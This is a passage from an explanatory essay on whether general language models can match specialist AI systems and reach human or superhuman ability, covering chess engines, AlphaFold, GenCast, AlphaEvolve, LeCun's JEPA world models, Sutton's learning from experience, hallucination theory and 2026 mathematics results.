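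Google and its data-science site Kaggle have run chess contests for language models since August 2025 as part of Game Arena. OpenAI's o3 beat Grok 4 in the final of the opening exhibition tournament (*OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final*). The models in the first rating list received only text, with no tools and no software to check that their moves were legal, according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the ratings, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 models (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). These ratings compare language models with one another, so they give little indication of how far the models trail specialist chess engines. At the launch, Google acknowledged in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that Stockfish and AlphaZero "would beat every frontier model without a doubt".

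Illegal moves suggest that the models lose track of the board. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, a blog post by jonathan (2026), argues this from the results of another test, ChessBench, and rates the models of July 2026 as barely novices. The post is weak evidence because Claude wrote its summary, but the explanation fits Vafa and colleagues' experiments with Othello, in which networks predicted legal moves while getting some squares of the board wrong.

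Transformers can play chess well when they are trained specifically for it. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters, tiny by the standards of language models, on positions from ten million human games. The chess engine Stockfish had evaluated the legal moves in these positions, which produced about 15 billion examples. From a position and a possible move, the network learned to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. It then played by choosing the legal move with the best prediction, without looking ahead. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only about 2,300 against other programs.

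A transformer can play excellent chess if it is trained on good enough chess data. Producing that data took a lot of computation, since Stockfish had to do the searching in advance, and the network still played worse than Stockfish. A language model's developers could include more chess in its training, and *ChessArena* found that doing so brought a model with 8 billion parameters close to the level of much larger ones. But they have little commercial reason to, because a model that can use a command line can run Stockfish.

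### Proteins and weather

DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 (2024) predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. General language models can explain what such a prediction means, but writing out thousands of atomic coordinates one token at a time is a poor way to produce the prediction itself. AlphaFold 3's training data are also very different from prose.

The method behind language models has worked well in biology. ESM3, a model from the company EvolutionaryScale, learned to fill in missing parts of 2.8 billion proteins, much as BERT filled in missing words. Its designers used it to create a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58 percent of its sequence with the closest known one. ESM3 is still a specialist system, since it can't answer a question in English. But the distinction between general and specialist systems isn't always clear. In 2025, OpenAI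 and the company Retro Biosciences further trained a small version of GPT-4o on protein data to redesign proteins that turn adult cells into stem cells.

Weather forecasting is even less suited to text. DeepMind's GenCast was trained on four decades of weather data and predicts more than 80 quantities, such as temperature and wind at different heights, at about a million points around the globe. A single snapshot therefore contains over 80 million numbers, which as text would be many times too long for an ordinary language model's context. In a comparison DeepMind published in 2024, GenCast beat the European weather centre's leading conventional forecast on 97.2 percent of 1,320 measures. It took eight minutes on one chip to produce a 15-day forecast. Language models are better suited to reading these forecasts and writing flood warnings based on them.

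General models can also direct specialist ones. In 2025, Kyle Swanson and colleagues at Stanford reported that a team of GPT-4o agents had planned how to design nanobodies, small antibody fragments, against new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. The agents chose a protein language model to suggest mutations, a version of AlphaFold to predict how the fragment would attach to the virus, and an older physics-based program to estimate how tightly. AlphaFold couldn't have planned the project, but the agents needed it for structural predictions that GPT-4o couldn't have made. Of the 92 designs the researchers tested in the laboratory, two bound better to recent variants.

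### AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, combines a general model, Gemini, with an automatic checker. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function to score the results. The software shows Gemini some of the best programs found so far, and Gemini proposes changes. The software then runs and scores each new version and keeps the promising ones for later prompts. Gemini can make many useless suggestions without doing any harm, because the checker discards them. Its changes are still more likely to be worth trying than random edits would be.

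DeepMind had already built a specialist system, AlphaTensor, for one of the tasks it gave AlphaEvolve. AlphaTensor, a 2022 relative of AlphaZero, treated the search for faster ways to multiply matrices as a game. The ordinary way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of numbers, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaTensor got down to 47, but only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1. AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 that also works for ordinary numbers. It then worked on a different kind of problem, assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres, where its solution recovers on average 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity.

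AlphaEvolve needs a function that scores programs quickly and is hard to game, so it suits algorithms and schedules but would not help with a company's strategy. Reinforcement learning is easier in mathematics than in writing for the same reason.

### What decides which one wins

Specialist systems are hard to beat in fields where the data are not text, and in fields where a simulator or an exact search can supply unlimited practice. Chess meets both conditions, while protein structure meets only the first, and its specialist systems depend on decades of laboratory results. AI laboratories could train general models to do mathematics, even though it had looked like a field for specialist systems because the proof checker Lean allows exact checking. People have written a great deal of mathematics in prose, and a program can check many answers without Lean.

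General models have an advantage when a task is varied or loosely specified. Someone handling an insurance claim may have to read an angry letter, look at a photograph of a damaged roof, find the relevant clause in the policy and write a tactful reply. A company could build a specialist system for each step, but it would also need something to decide which steps each claim requires. The claim may also raise a question nobody planned for, such as whether a tenant's solar panels count as part of the roof. A specialist system that wasn't trained on such a question can't give a useful answer, while a general model at least has relevant knowledge to draw on.

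A better general model also improves on its predecessor at thousands of tasks at once, including many that nobody at the laboratory thought about, whereas the owner of a specialist has to pay for each improvement. This is roughly what happened to BloombergGPT, and it makes investing in a small lead over general models risky unless the specialist has data or tools they can't get. Sellergren and colleagues show a way to limit that risk. Their specialist began as a general model, so developers can repeat the tuning when a better one comes out.

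### Small specialised language models

A specialist model's lower cost can make it the better choice even when its answers are slightly worse. A language model does roughly two calculations per parameter for each token, so one with 345 million parameters needs about 500 times less computation than GPT-3. Sellergren and colleagues report a 500-fold difference in computing cost between the smallest MedGemma, with 4 billion parameters, and the most expensive general model they tested. A hospital can also run a small model on its own computers, which keeps patient records in the building and lets the model work when the internet connection fails. The hospital can keep the same version for years, which helps when regulators want to know exactly what was tested.

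Peter Belcak and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA argued in 2025 that small models should handle most tasks inside AI agents. Many of these tasks are repetitive, such as turning a request into a command or filling in a form, and they estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They propose recording what an agent asks its large model to do, grouping the recurring requests and training a small model for each group. The large model would then handle only the remaining requests.

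A small model doesn't have to be specialised. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) looked for models that emergency departments could run quickly on their own hardware, and found that small general models often beat small medical ones. Small models also lose some abilities altogether. In a simulated consultation, where the model had to question a patient and reach a diagnosis, the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma had trouble even following the instructions, while the 27-billion-parameter version did better than human physicians on one set of cases. A company with fifty small models also has to maintain and test each one, which can cost more than it saves on computing.

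### The "no free lunch" theorems

Some people argue that a general system must lose to specialists as a matter of mathematics, and cite the "no free lunch" theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s. Their theorem for search problems can be written as

$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2)$$

Here f is a problem, a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub> are two search methods, and d is the list of results that a method gets from m different attempts. The sum covers every possible problem. The equation means that if all problems are equally likely, any two methods do equally well on average, even if one of them searches at random.

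Prediction works the same way. Suppose a system has to predict three yes-or-no outcomes it hasn't seen. If all eight possible combinations are equally likely, any set of guesses gets 1.5 right on average. Studying earlier outcomes doesn't help, because under this assumption they carry no information about future ones.

The theorems imply that every learner needs some assumption about what the world is like, but not that the assumption has to be narrow. Almost all possible problems in the sum are patternless noise, which nobody needs to solve. The problems people care about share much structure. Solomonoff's ideal predictor assumes only that simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones. That is enough to avoid the theorems' conclusion, which requires all problems to count equally. Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2023 that neural networks have a similar bias toward simplicity,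 and that this bias explains why one type of network can succeed in such different fields.

The no-free-lunch theorems don't favour specialist systems. Averaged over all possible problems, Stockfish's search does no better than any other method. It wins at chess because its assumptions suit chess. The theorems don't rule out a larger system that uses the same assumptions when it recognises a chess position, or that runs Stockfish itself.

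Limited capacity, which hurt Gato's performance, is a better reason to expect a tradeoff between breadth and skill at individual tasks. This tradeoff seems to weaken as models grow and developers learn to mix their training data. Sellergren and colleagues trained Gemma 3 to interpret medical images using only about 12 percent medical data in the main stage and general data for the rest. The resulting model, MedGemma, was much better at medicine and only slightly worse on general tests.

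## What do critics think language models lack?

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of researchers in its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. Of 475 respondents, 76 percent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

The survey question didn't mention language models, though people often cite the result as a verdict on them. A researcher could have answered "very unlikely" whether they thought language models needed only a better memory or were useless for reaching AGI. It is also unclear whether "current approaches" included reinforcement learning on reasoning, since DeepSeek had published R1 only two months earlier. Models trained that way have since reached gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad and learned to complete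 much longer software tasks. The majority may still be right, because by most definitions AGI hasn't arrived, but much of the progress since the survey has not come from scaling alone.

Many people now accept that making language models larger won't be enough. Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) calls this view "more or less consensus". Genewein and colleagues accept that the current approach may reach its "natural" limits by the end of the decade, and they count new paradigms among four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence. They also expect models to learn from data that the models themselves generate by acting in simulations and in the real world. None of this means that language models are a dead end, but Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, makes that much stronger claim. According to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun,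 "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026), he told an audience in Paris in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to humanlike intelligence.

### A model of the physical world

LeCun thinks an intelligent system needs a world model. In AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), he defines this as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of picking up a coffee mug. The hand has to allow for the mug's shape, its own motion and the forces where they touch, and very little of this is written down.

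Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports LeCun's argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online. LeCun has often supported this by calculating that a four-year-old has taken in as much raw data through sight alone as a large language model does from text. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two megabytes a second, for a total of about 115 terabytes. A model trained on thirty trillion tokens, at three bytes each, takes in 90 terabytes.

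Bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, though. Most of what a child sees each second is nearly identical to what it saw the second before. LeCun considers this redundancy useful because it makes the world predictable enough to learn from. But children born blind also learn to talk, reason and plan, so intelligence can't depend on the amount of visual data. They can still touch and move things, which a text predictor can't.

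His other argument is about what a network should predict. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because there are only about 100,000 of them, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. A network that has to produce a single frame will tend to blur the possibilities together or waste capacity on details such as moving leaves. AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded after leaving Meta, says generative prediction has worked astonishingly well for language but does not work well for data from cameras and other sensors, much of which is unpredictable.

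LeCun proposed an alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He called it a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Two networks learn together. An encoder turns video into lists of numbers, called a representation, and a predictor fills in the representation of whatever part of the video is missing. No part of the system has to draw the missing pixels. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained such a system at Meta, with LeCun among them, to minimise

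$$\lVert P(\Delta, E(x)) - \bar{E}(y)\rVert_1$$

Here y is a video clip and x is the same clip with patches removed. E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and Δ gives the predictor the locations of the missing patches. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and target numbers. If a leaf's position is unpredictable, the encoder can lower this loss by leaving that position out of the representation.

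An encoder could also make prediction trivial by giving every video the same numbers. The predictor would then always be right without having learned anything. To prevent this, the targets come from Ē, a copy of the encoder whose parameters are a slow-moving average of E's. Training adjusts E and P to match the copy's output, but never adjusts the copy to make the match easier.

Assran and colleagues trained the system on more than a million hours of internet video, then fixed the encoder's parameters. They trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with a record of how the arm had moved. The recordings had no labels to say what the arm was meant to be doing or whether it had succeeded. From the current representation z, the arm's position s and a possible action a, this predictor estimated the representation that would follow. To give the robot a task, the researchers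 showed it a photograph of the desired result, which the encoder turned into a representation z<sub>g</sub>. The software then looked for

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\,\lVert P(a;\,s,\,z) - z_g\rVert_1$$

that is, the action expected to bring the scene closest to the photograph. It tried 800 random actions, drew new ones near the best of them, and did this ten times. The robot made the chosen movement, and the search began again from the new scene. MuZero also planned with learned representations, but it had needed rewards from its game.

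The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that had learned from over a million recordings to copy human-controlled robots. They had trained Octo further on the same kind of arm.

| Task (percent of trials successful) | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a given place | 100 | 100 |
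| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 10 | 65 |

These figures are rough because they are averages over ten trials in each laboratory. V-JEPA 2 succeeded more often at moving a box than at only grasping it, even though moving the box requires grasping it. The robot also had more help with the moving task. It got three photographs, showing the object in its grip, near its destination and in place, and the software switched between them at fixed times.

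A comparison of V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, a model that generates video, supports LeCun's objection to predicting every detail. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each action. Cosmos took four minutes, even though it evaluated a tenth as many possible actions, and it never completed the moving task. However, the researchers had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked for V-JEPA 2, and its predictions became less accurate further into the future, which made long plans unreliable.

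AMI Labs is trying to build on this work. LeCun is its executive chairman and Alexandre LeBrun, who founded a health technology company, is its chief executive, according to Fortune (2025). Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $3.5 billion less than three months after it was founded. Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas* reports that Michael Rabbat, a co-founder who worked on V-JEPA 2, has since said the company is still doing research and has no plans to announce products or dates.

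Other builders of world models disagree with LeCun about leaving out the pixels. PAN 2, which a university in Abu Dhabi released in November 2026, predicts changes in an internal representation and then reconstructs the video. Its developers say that reconstructing the video lets them check the predictions against what really happens, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026). A JEPA's predictions are harder to check because they are lists of numbers, and a person can't tell from reading them whether a cup has fallen over.

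### Can language models learn to control robots?

Developers of language models answer LeCun by pointing out that current models also train on images and video, and that some already control robots. A vision-language-action model starts as a language model that can read images. Developers then train it on recordings of robots at work until it can turn a camera image and an instruction such as "put the plates in the sink" into movements. It begins this training with what it learned about plates and sinks in pretraining, and people can give it tasks in words.

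The American company Physical Intelligence tested how well this transfers to new places in *π0.5* (2025). About 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework in around 100 homes made up only 2.4 percent of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from other robots, other tasks and the web. The robots then tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in. Performance improved as the researchers added homes to the training data, and with about 100 homes the model did almost as well as one trained in the test homes. In 2026 the company reported that a later model, π0.7, could operate an air fryer, which had barely appeared in its training data, when a person talked it through the steps.

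Robot models can also fail when very little has changed. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) took models that succeeded about 95 percent of the time on a popular set of simulated tasks, then moved the camera or changed the arm's starting position, and their success rate fell below 30 percent. The models also tended to ignore the wording of their instructions, apparently because the scene alone had been enough to identify the task in the original tests. High scores on a fixed set of tasks are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned how objects behave, though home robots that cope with a new kitchen are impressive. V-JEPA 2 was also sensitive to camera position, so this weakness doesn't clearly favour either side.

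Researchers are also starting to combine the two approaches. When Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, the combined model answered questions about videos better than other models of its size. They suggest that future versions should take goals in words, since a robot's owner will rarely have a photograph of the completed task. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) builds robot controllers on the same kind of visual representation.

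How much this matters for AGI depends partly on the definition. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of theirs. LeCun goes further and argues that planning of any kind requires a model of cause and effect that text can't provide. There is little evidence for that so far. Language models have learned to complete much longer programming tasks without anything like a JEPA, while the world models that control robots still plan only a few seconds ahead.

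### Learning from experience

In his September 2025 interview with Patel, Rich Sutton argued that a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. If a web page says that a herbal tea cures migraine, pretraining rewards the model for predicting that sentence, whether or not the tea works. An agent that gave people the tea and observed them would find out whether it did. Sutton concluded that text prediction has no real goal and no ground truth, by which he meant something outside the text that could show an answer to be wrong.

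Sutton presents his alternative in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), written with David Silver, who had led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo. They divide recent AI into three eras, as TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* explains. AlphaGo belonged to an era of simulation, and GPT-3 began an era of human data. The era of experience, in which agents learn mostly from the results of their actions, began in 2024 with AlphaProof.

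Silver and Sutton expect agents of this kind to learn over months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation. The agents would act through computers and machines as well as by talking, and their rewards would come from measurements of the world. A fitness coach could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a system that designs materials could learn from laboratory tests. The user would still choose the goal, and another network would learn which measurements best reflected what the user wanted. This is meant to prevent obvious failures, such as a coach lowering someone's heart rate without making them healthier. It also makes the system depend on human judgment again, since only the user can report that the network has picked the wrong measurements.

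Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof and DeepSeek's R1, which both went well beyond what imitation alone had given them. But both systems started from human data, so neither shows that AI can do without it. By Silver and Sutton's own account, AlphaProof began with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated a hundred million more. R1 got most of its first correct answers from what its base model, V3-Base, had learned from text.

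Developers of language models can reply that they have already followed much of Sutton's advice. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that reinforcement learning had used about as much computing power as pretraining. A model rewarded for making a program pass its tests has both a goal and a ground truth. This is a good answer to the claim that language models only imitate, which was a fair description of GPT-3 but no longer fits the models of 2026.

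It gives Sutton less of what he wants, because the rewards still come mainly from checks that developers prepare in advance, and the learning stops before customers get the model. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes Oak Lab, a company Sutton founded with a former student to build agents that keep learning. The founders hold that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned will always need correcting. They therefore call synthetic data "a big mistake". Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, think data that models generate in simulation could help make up for a shortage of human text. Simulation has worked well for games and robot hands, but it is less promising for social situations such as conflicts between coworkers.

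According to NUS, the university in Singapore where he was speaking, Sutton has predicted that people will come to see language models as a "momentary fixation". In the Sequoia interview he was milder and put them at roughly a quarter of intelligence. Silver has left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that has raised about a billion dollars to build systems that learn from their own experience instead of from human data. So far no system that learned this way has come close to a language model's breadth. The agents in XLand adapted quickly to new games, but people had to write the software that generated them.

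Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini project, takes a middle position. He said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026). He thinks their reasoning is becoming more general, but they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

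### Learning from fewer examples

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he said that AI had returned to an age of research, mainly because models generalise far worse than people do. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models are a more extreme version of the first. Developers gather every contest problem they can find and generate more, but a model that wins contests still keeps putting the same bug back into a customer's program.

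Driving is the usual example. A writer for Transformer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a Florida licence. At 30 miles an hour that is 1,500 miles, and Waymo's cars have driven over 130,000 times as far. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of Waymo's miles came after its cars could already drive, and passengers were paying for many of them. Waymo also wants its cars to crash much less often than a newly qualified teenager does. The teenager has also spent sixteen years learning how objects move and what pedestrians are likely to do, with a brain that evolution shaped for such things. Even allowing generously for all this, people seem to need far less practice.

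A language model's pretraining could serve the same purpose as those sixteen years. Models can already pick up simple tasks from a prompt and work out many of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. Chollet thinks a different method would need far less data and computing power. In 2025 he co-founded a company, Ndea, to work on program synthesis, which searches for a short program that explains the examples. Three examples can be enough to find a program that is exactly right, such as one that colours in every enclosed shape, and it will still be right on a grid a hundred times larger. But the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, so Ndea wants to use neural networks to suggest which ones to try. AlphaEvolve does something similar with a language model.

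### Learning after release

Developers stop changing a model's parameters before they release it. If a lawyer spends a morning explaining how her firm drafts leases, the model can use the explanation while it stays in the context, but the next conversation starts without it. Products get around this by saving notes and past conversations and putting the relevant ones into later prompts. This works well for facts and preferences, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as playing the violin.

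Researchers can instead continue the training, but a neural network uses the same parameters for many things, so training it on something new can damage what it learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues trained a small language model on new facts, then retested it on general-knowledge questions it could answer before. Its score on those questions fell by 89 percent after ordinary training, and by 71 percent after a common method that trains only a small set of added parameters.

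Their own method reduced the loss to 11 percent, and the model learned the new facts just as well. The model had a large table of memory slots and used only a few of them for each token. During the new training, the researchers changed only the slots that the new facts used much more than ordinary text did. So forgetting seems avoidable in language models, though remembering a list of facts is much easier than getting better at a job over a year.

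Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and credits the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. The published evidence for that algorithm concerns a different problem, in which networks gradually become worse at learning new tasks. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of small image-recognition tasks in turn. In one experiment, accuracy on the latest task fell from 89 percent early on to 77 percent by the 2,000th, about what a network with no hidden layers achieves. Continual backprop prevents this decline by regularly resetting a few of the least useful units to random values. Continual learning requires a network that can keep learning, but these results don't show that the network still remembers the first task after the 2,000th.

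Companies also have practical reasons to keep parameters fixed. A company can test one version of a model and know what it is selling. If the model learned from every customer, it might repeat one client's secrets to another, users could deliberately teach it bad behavior, and the company would have to keep retesting it.

### Reliability

Language models sometimes state falsehoods with complete confidence, which researchers call hallucination. Some critics regard this as proof that prediction is the wrong foundation. Adam Kalai and colleagues, three of the four from OpenAI, examined the question mathematically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). One of their results concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. Leaving out some small terms, it says that after pretraining

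$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \delta$$

Here s is the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data, and δ measures the model's miscalibration, or how far its probabilities differ from how often it is right. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a well-calibrated model will get at least about 20 percent of birthday questions wrong. This follows from an old statistical argument that if many facts appear only once in a sample, many others probably don't appear at all. The data can't help a model guess those missing facts.

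The theorem applies to a model that has only been pretrained and that imitates human writing. It doesn't prove that a finished product must hallucinate. A program that looked up birthdays in a database and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never state a wrong birthday. It would predict text badly, because people seldom write "I don't know" in biographies, so its δ would be large and an error rate of zero would be consistent with the theorem.

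Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists after later training because most tests reward guessing. An answer with a 10 percent chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. OpenAI illustrated this with two small models on a test of obscure facts. o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and almost never declined to answer. A version of GPT-5 got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined the rest. If only correct answers count, o4-mini scores slightly higher. The researchers propose telling models to answer only above a stated level of confidence and deducting points for errors. With a deduction of three points, answering raises the expected score only if the answer has more than a 75 percent chance of being right. A model would then score better by declining when it is unsure, but it can do this well only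 if it can tell when it is likely to be wrong.

LeCun also argues more generally that the risk of a fatal mistake grows with every token a model writes, much as it does with every step an agent takes on a long task. This would be a serious problem if models could never recover from a mistake, but reasoning models often notice their errors and go back. They now write tens of thousands of tokens on a single problem, and they solve many of these problems. JEPAs can have the same weakness, as V-JEPA 2's errors also build up when it predicts further ahead.

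Gary Marcus traces the problem to how neural networks store knowledge. A database holds a person's date of birth in one place, where a program can look it up or correct it. A neural network has no separate record for such a fact, because it spreads the fact over parameters it also uses for other things. Marcus also argues that networks don't reliably apply a rule to every case it covers. For decades he has advocated neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols, such as logical rules, databases and ordinary computer programs.

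Marcus found support in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which researchers at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, so ten discs need 1,023. The models solved small versions, but beyond a certain size they failed every time, even when the prompt spelled out the method. Marcus pointed out that Herbert Simon's programs had solved this puzzle in the 1950s.

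Alex Lawsen, a researcher at a grant-making foundation, replied that the largest versions needed more text than the models could write, and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When he instead asked for a short program that would print the moves, the models wrote one. This weakens the claim that they didn't understand the method, but it doesn't fully answer Marcus, because the models had failed on some puzzles well within their length limit, and careful people with pencil and paper can follow a written procedure for a long time.

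A language model that writes a program and runs it is itself a neurosymbolic system, at least loosely. Marcus made this point in 2025, arguing that o3's use of a code interpreter had vindicated him. AlphaProof fits the description better, since the proof checker Lean checks every step. Developers could equally say that the language model learned to use a computer, as people do. In most current products, the model decides when to run a program or look something up, and it can skip the step and answer from memory. AlphaProof can't skip Lean's check, and a proof that Lean rejects doesn't count. Marcus would like more systems built that way, but there is no equivalent of Lean for most of the questions people ask.

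## Can a model trained on human text surpass humans?

LeCun, Sutton and Marcus argue that language models lack something that people have. A simpler argument rests only on how the models are trained. People wrote the training text, and pretraining rewards a model for predicting what a person would write next, so a perfect imitator would be no better than people. It might be much worse than the best of them, since experts wrote only a small part of the internet.

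Training a model to predict human text need not limit it to human ability, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists some very large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The page's author only had to choose pairs of primes and multiply them. A model reads the product first, so it would have to factor each number to predict what follows. If the numbers had several hundred digits, no known method could do that on ordinary computers in a human lifetime. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for over two decades, used examples of this kind in a 2023 essay. Reports of experiments are a more realistic example. The scientist copied the result from an instrument, but the model has to work out what the instrument would have shown. The model's log loss can keep falling even after it has become better at this than the scientist.

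A language model's output may stay at human level even though its training objective doesn't limit it to that level. A model that can spot the mistake in a student's proof will still build on the mistake if that is the most likely continuation. Developers have to do more than sample likely text to get better-than-human work from a predictor.

### Combining many people

One way is to let people's mistakes cancel out. If three independent judges are each right 60 percent of the time, the chance that at least two of them are right is

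$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. With 101 such judges, it is right about 98 percent of the time. The judges have to be right more often than not, though. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of three is right just 35.2 percent of the time. They also have to make different mistakes, since three judges who always agree are no better than one.

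A language model can work like this kind of vote because its probabilities reflect what many different people would have written. Suppose that in some chess position half the players in the training data choose the best move, 30 percent choose a second move and 20 percent a third. A model that samples from those probabilities plays the best move half the time, like the average player. But developers can change a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the best move's share rises to 66 percent, and as the temperature approaches zero, the model plays that move almost every time.

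Edwin Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on chess games from the site Lichess, using only games between players rated below a certain limit. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached ratings of about 1,500. At a temperature of 1, they did not outplay the people whose games they learned from. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 showed no gain at any temperature, which the researchers attributed to a lack of diversity in the games.

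The experiment disproves the simplest form of the ceiling argument, since these models learned only by imitation. But the people they imitated were amateurs, and voting can't find a move that hardly any of them would have chosen, just as a poll of the world's number theorists in 2025 would not have produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

A model can also combine what different people know. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of medical papers described how fish oil affects the blood, while another described the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. The two sets of papers hardly cited each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, although he was not a doctor and had run no experiment. A model trained on both sets of papers might make many such connections, and someone would then have to test them.

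### Checking results

Verifiable rewards get around the ceiling more directly, because a program can check an answer whether or not a person would have written it. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human by learning from rewards for winning, with no human games to copy. A language model starts from human text, but reinforcement learning can then favour any approach that works, including one that was very rare in that text.

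Genewein and colleagues list other advantages of digital systems that grow with computing power. A model can process several books in seconds. More chips can speed up its reasoning or let it follow many lines of reasoning at once. Its owner can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, so training one expert provides as many experts as there are chips to run them. Identical copies can also pool what they learn from separate experiences by averaging their parameter updates, whereas a surgeon who has performed 10,000 operations can pass on only what she can describe or demonstrate. Genewein and colleagues add that a record of what another system saw and did may not be enough to learn which of its actions caused the result.

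Running more copies of a model helps only if the model has some chance of solving the problem. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote among a thousand of them helps less than a vote among a thousand different people. Speed and copying matter most when a reliable check can pick out a rare success. In a forty-year career, a mathematician is unlikely to find an idea that turns up once in 100,000 attempts, but a data centre can make that many attempts in a day.

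### Research mathematics in 2026

The ceiling argument should therefore fail first in mathematics, where it faced its strongest challenge in 2026. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent of a corrected set, roughly what one would expect from a team of specialists. This doesn't show that a model can surpass specialists, because the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers.

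Open problems are a better test. In May, an OpenAI model resolved a question Paul Erdős posed about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* describes the result as a counterexample to a conjecture that mathematicians had been unable to settle for decades.

In September OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move:

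$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}}{\partial t} + (\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla)\mathbf{u} = \nu\nabla^2\mathbf{u} - \nabla p + \mathbf{f}, \qquad \nabla\cdot\mathbf{u}=0$$

Here **u** is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and **f** an outside force. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can break down, or "blow up", in a finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each. OpenAI's agents found a blow-up in the forced version, which lets the mathematician choose a smooth outside force. The institute's official statement of the problem allows such a force, but the case with no outside force is harder.

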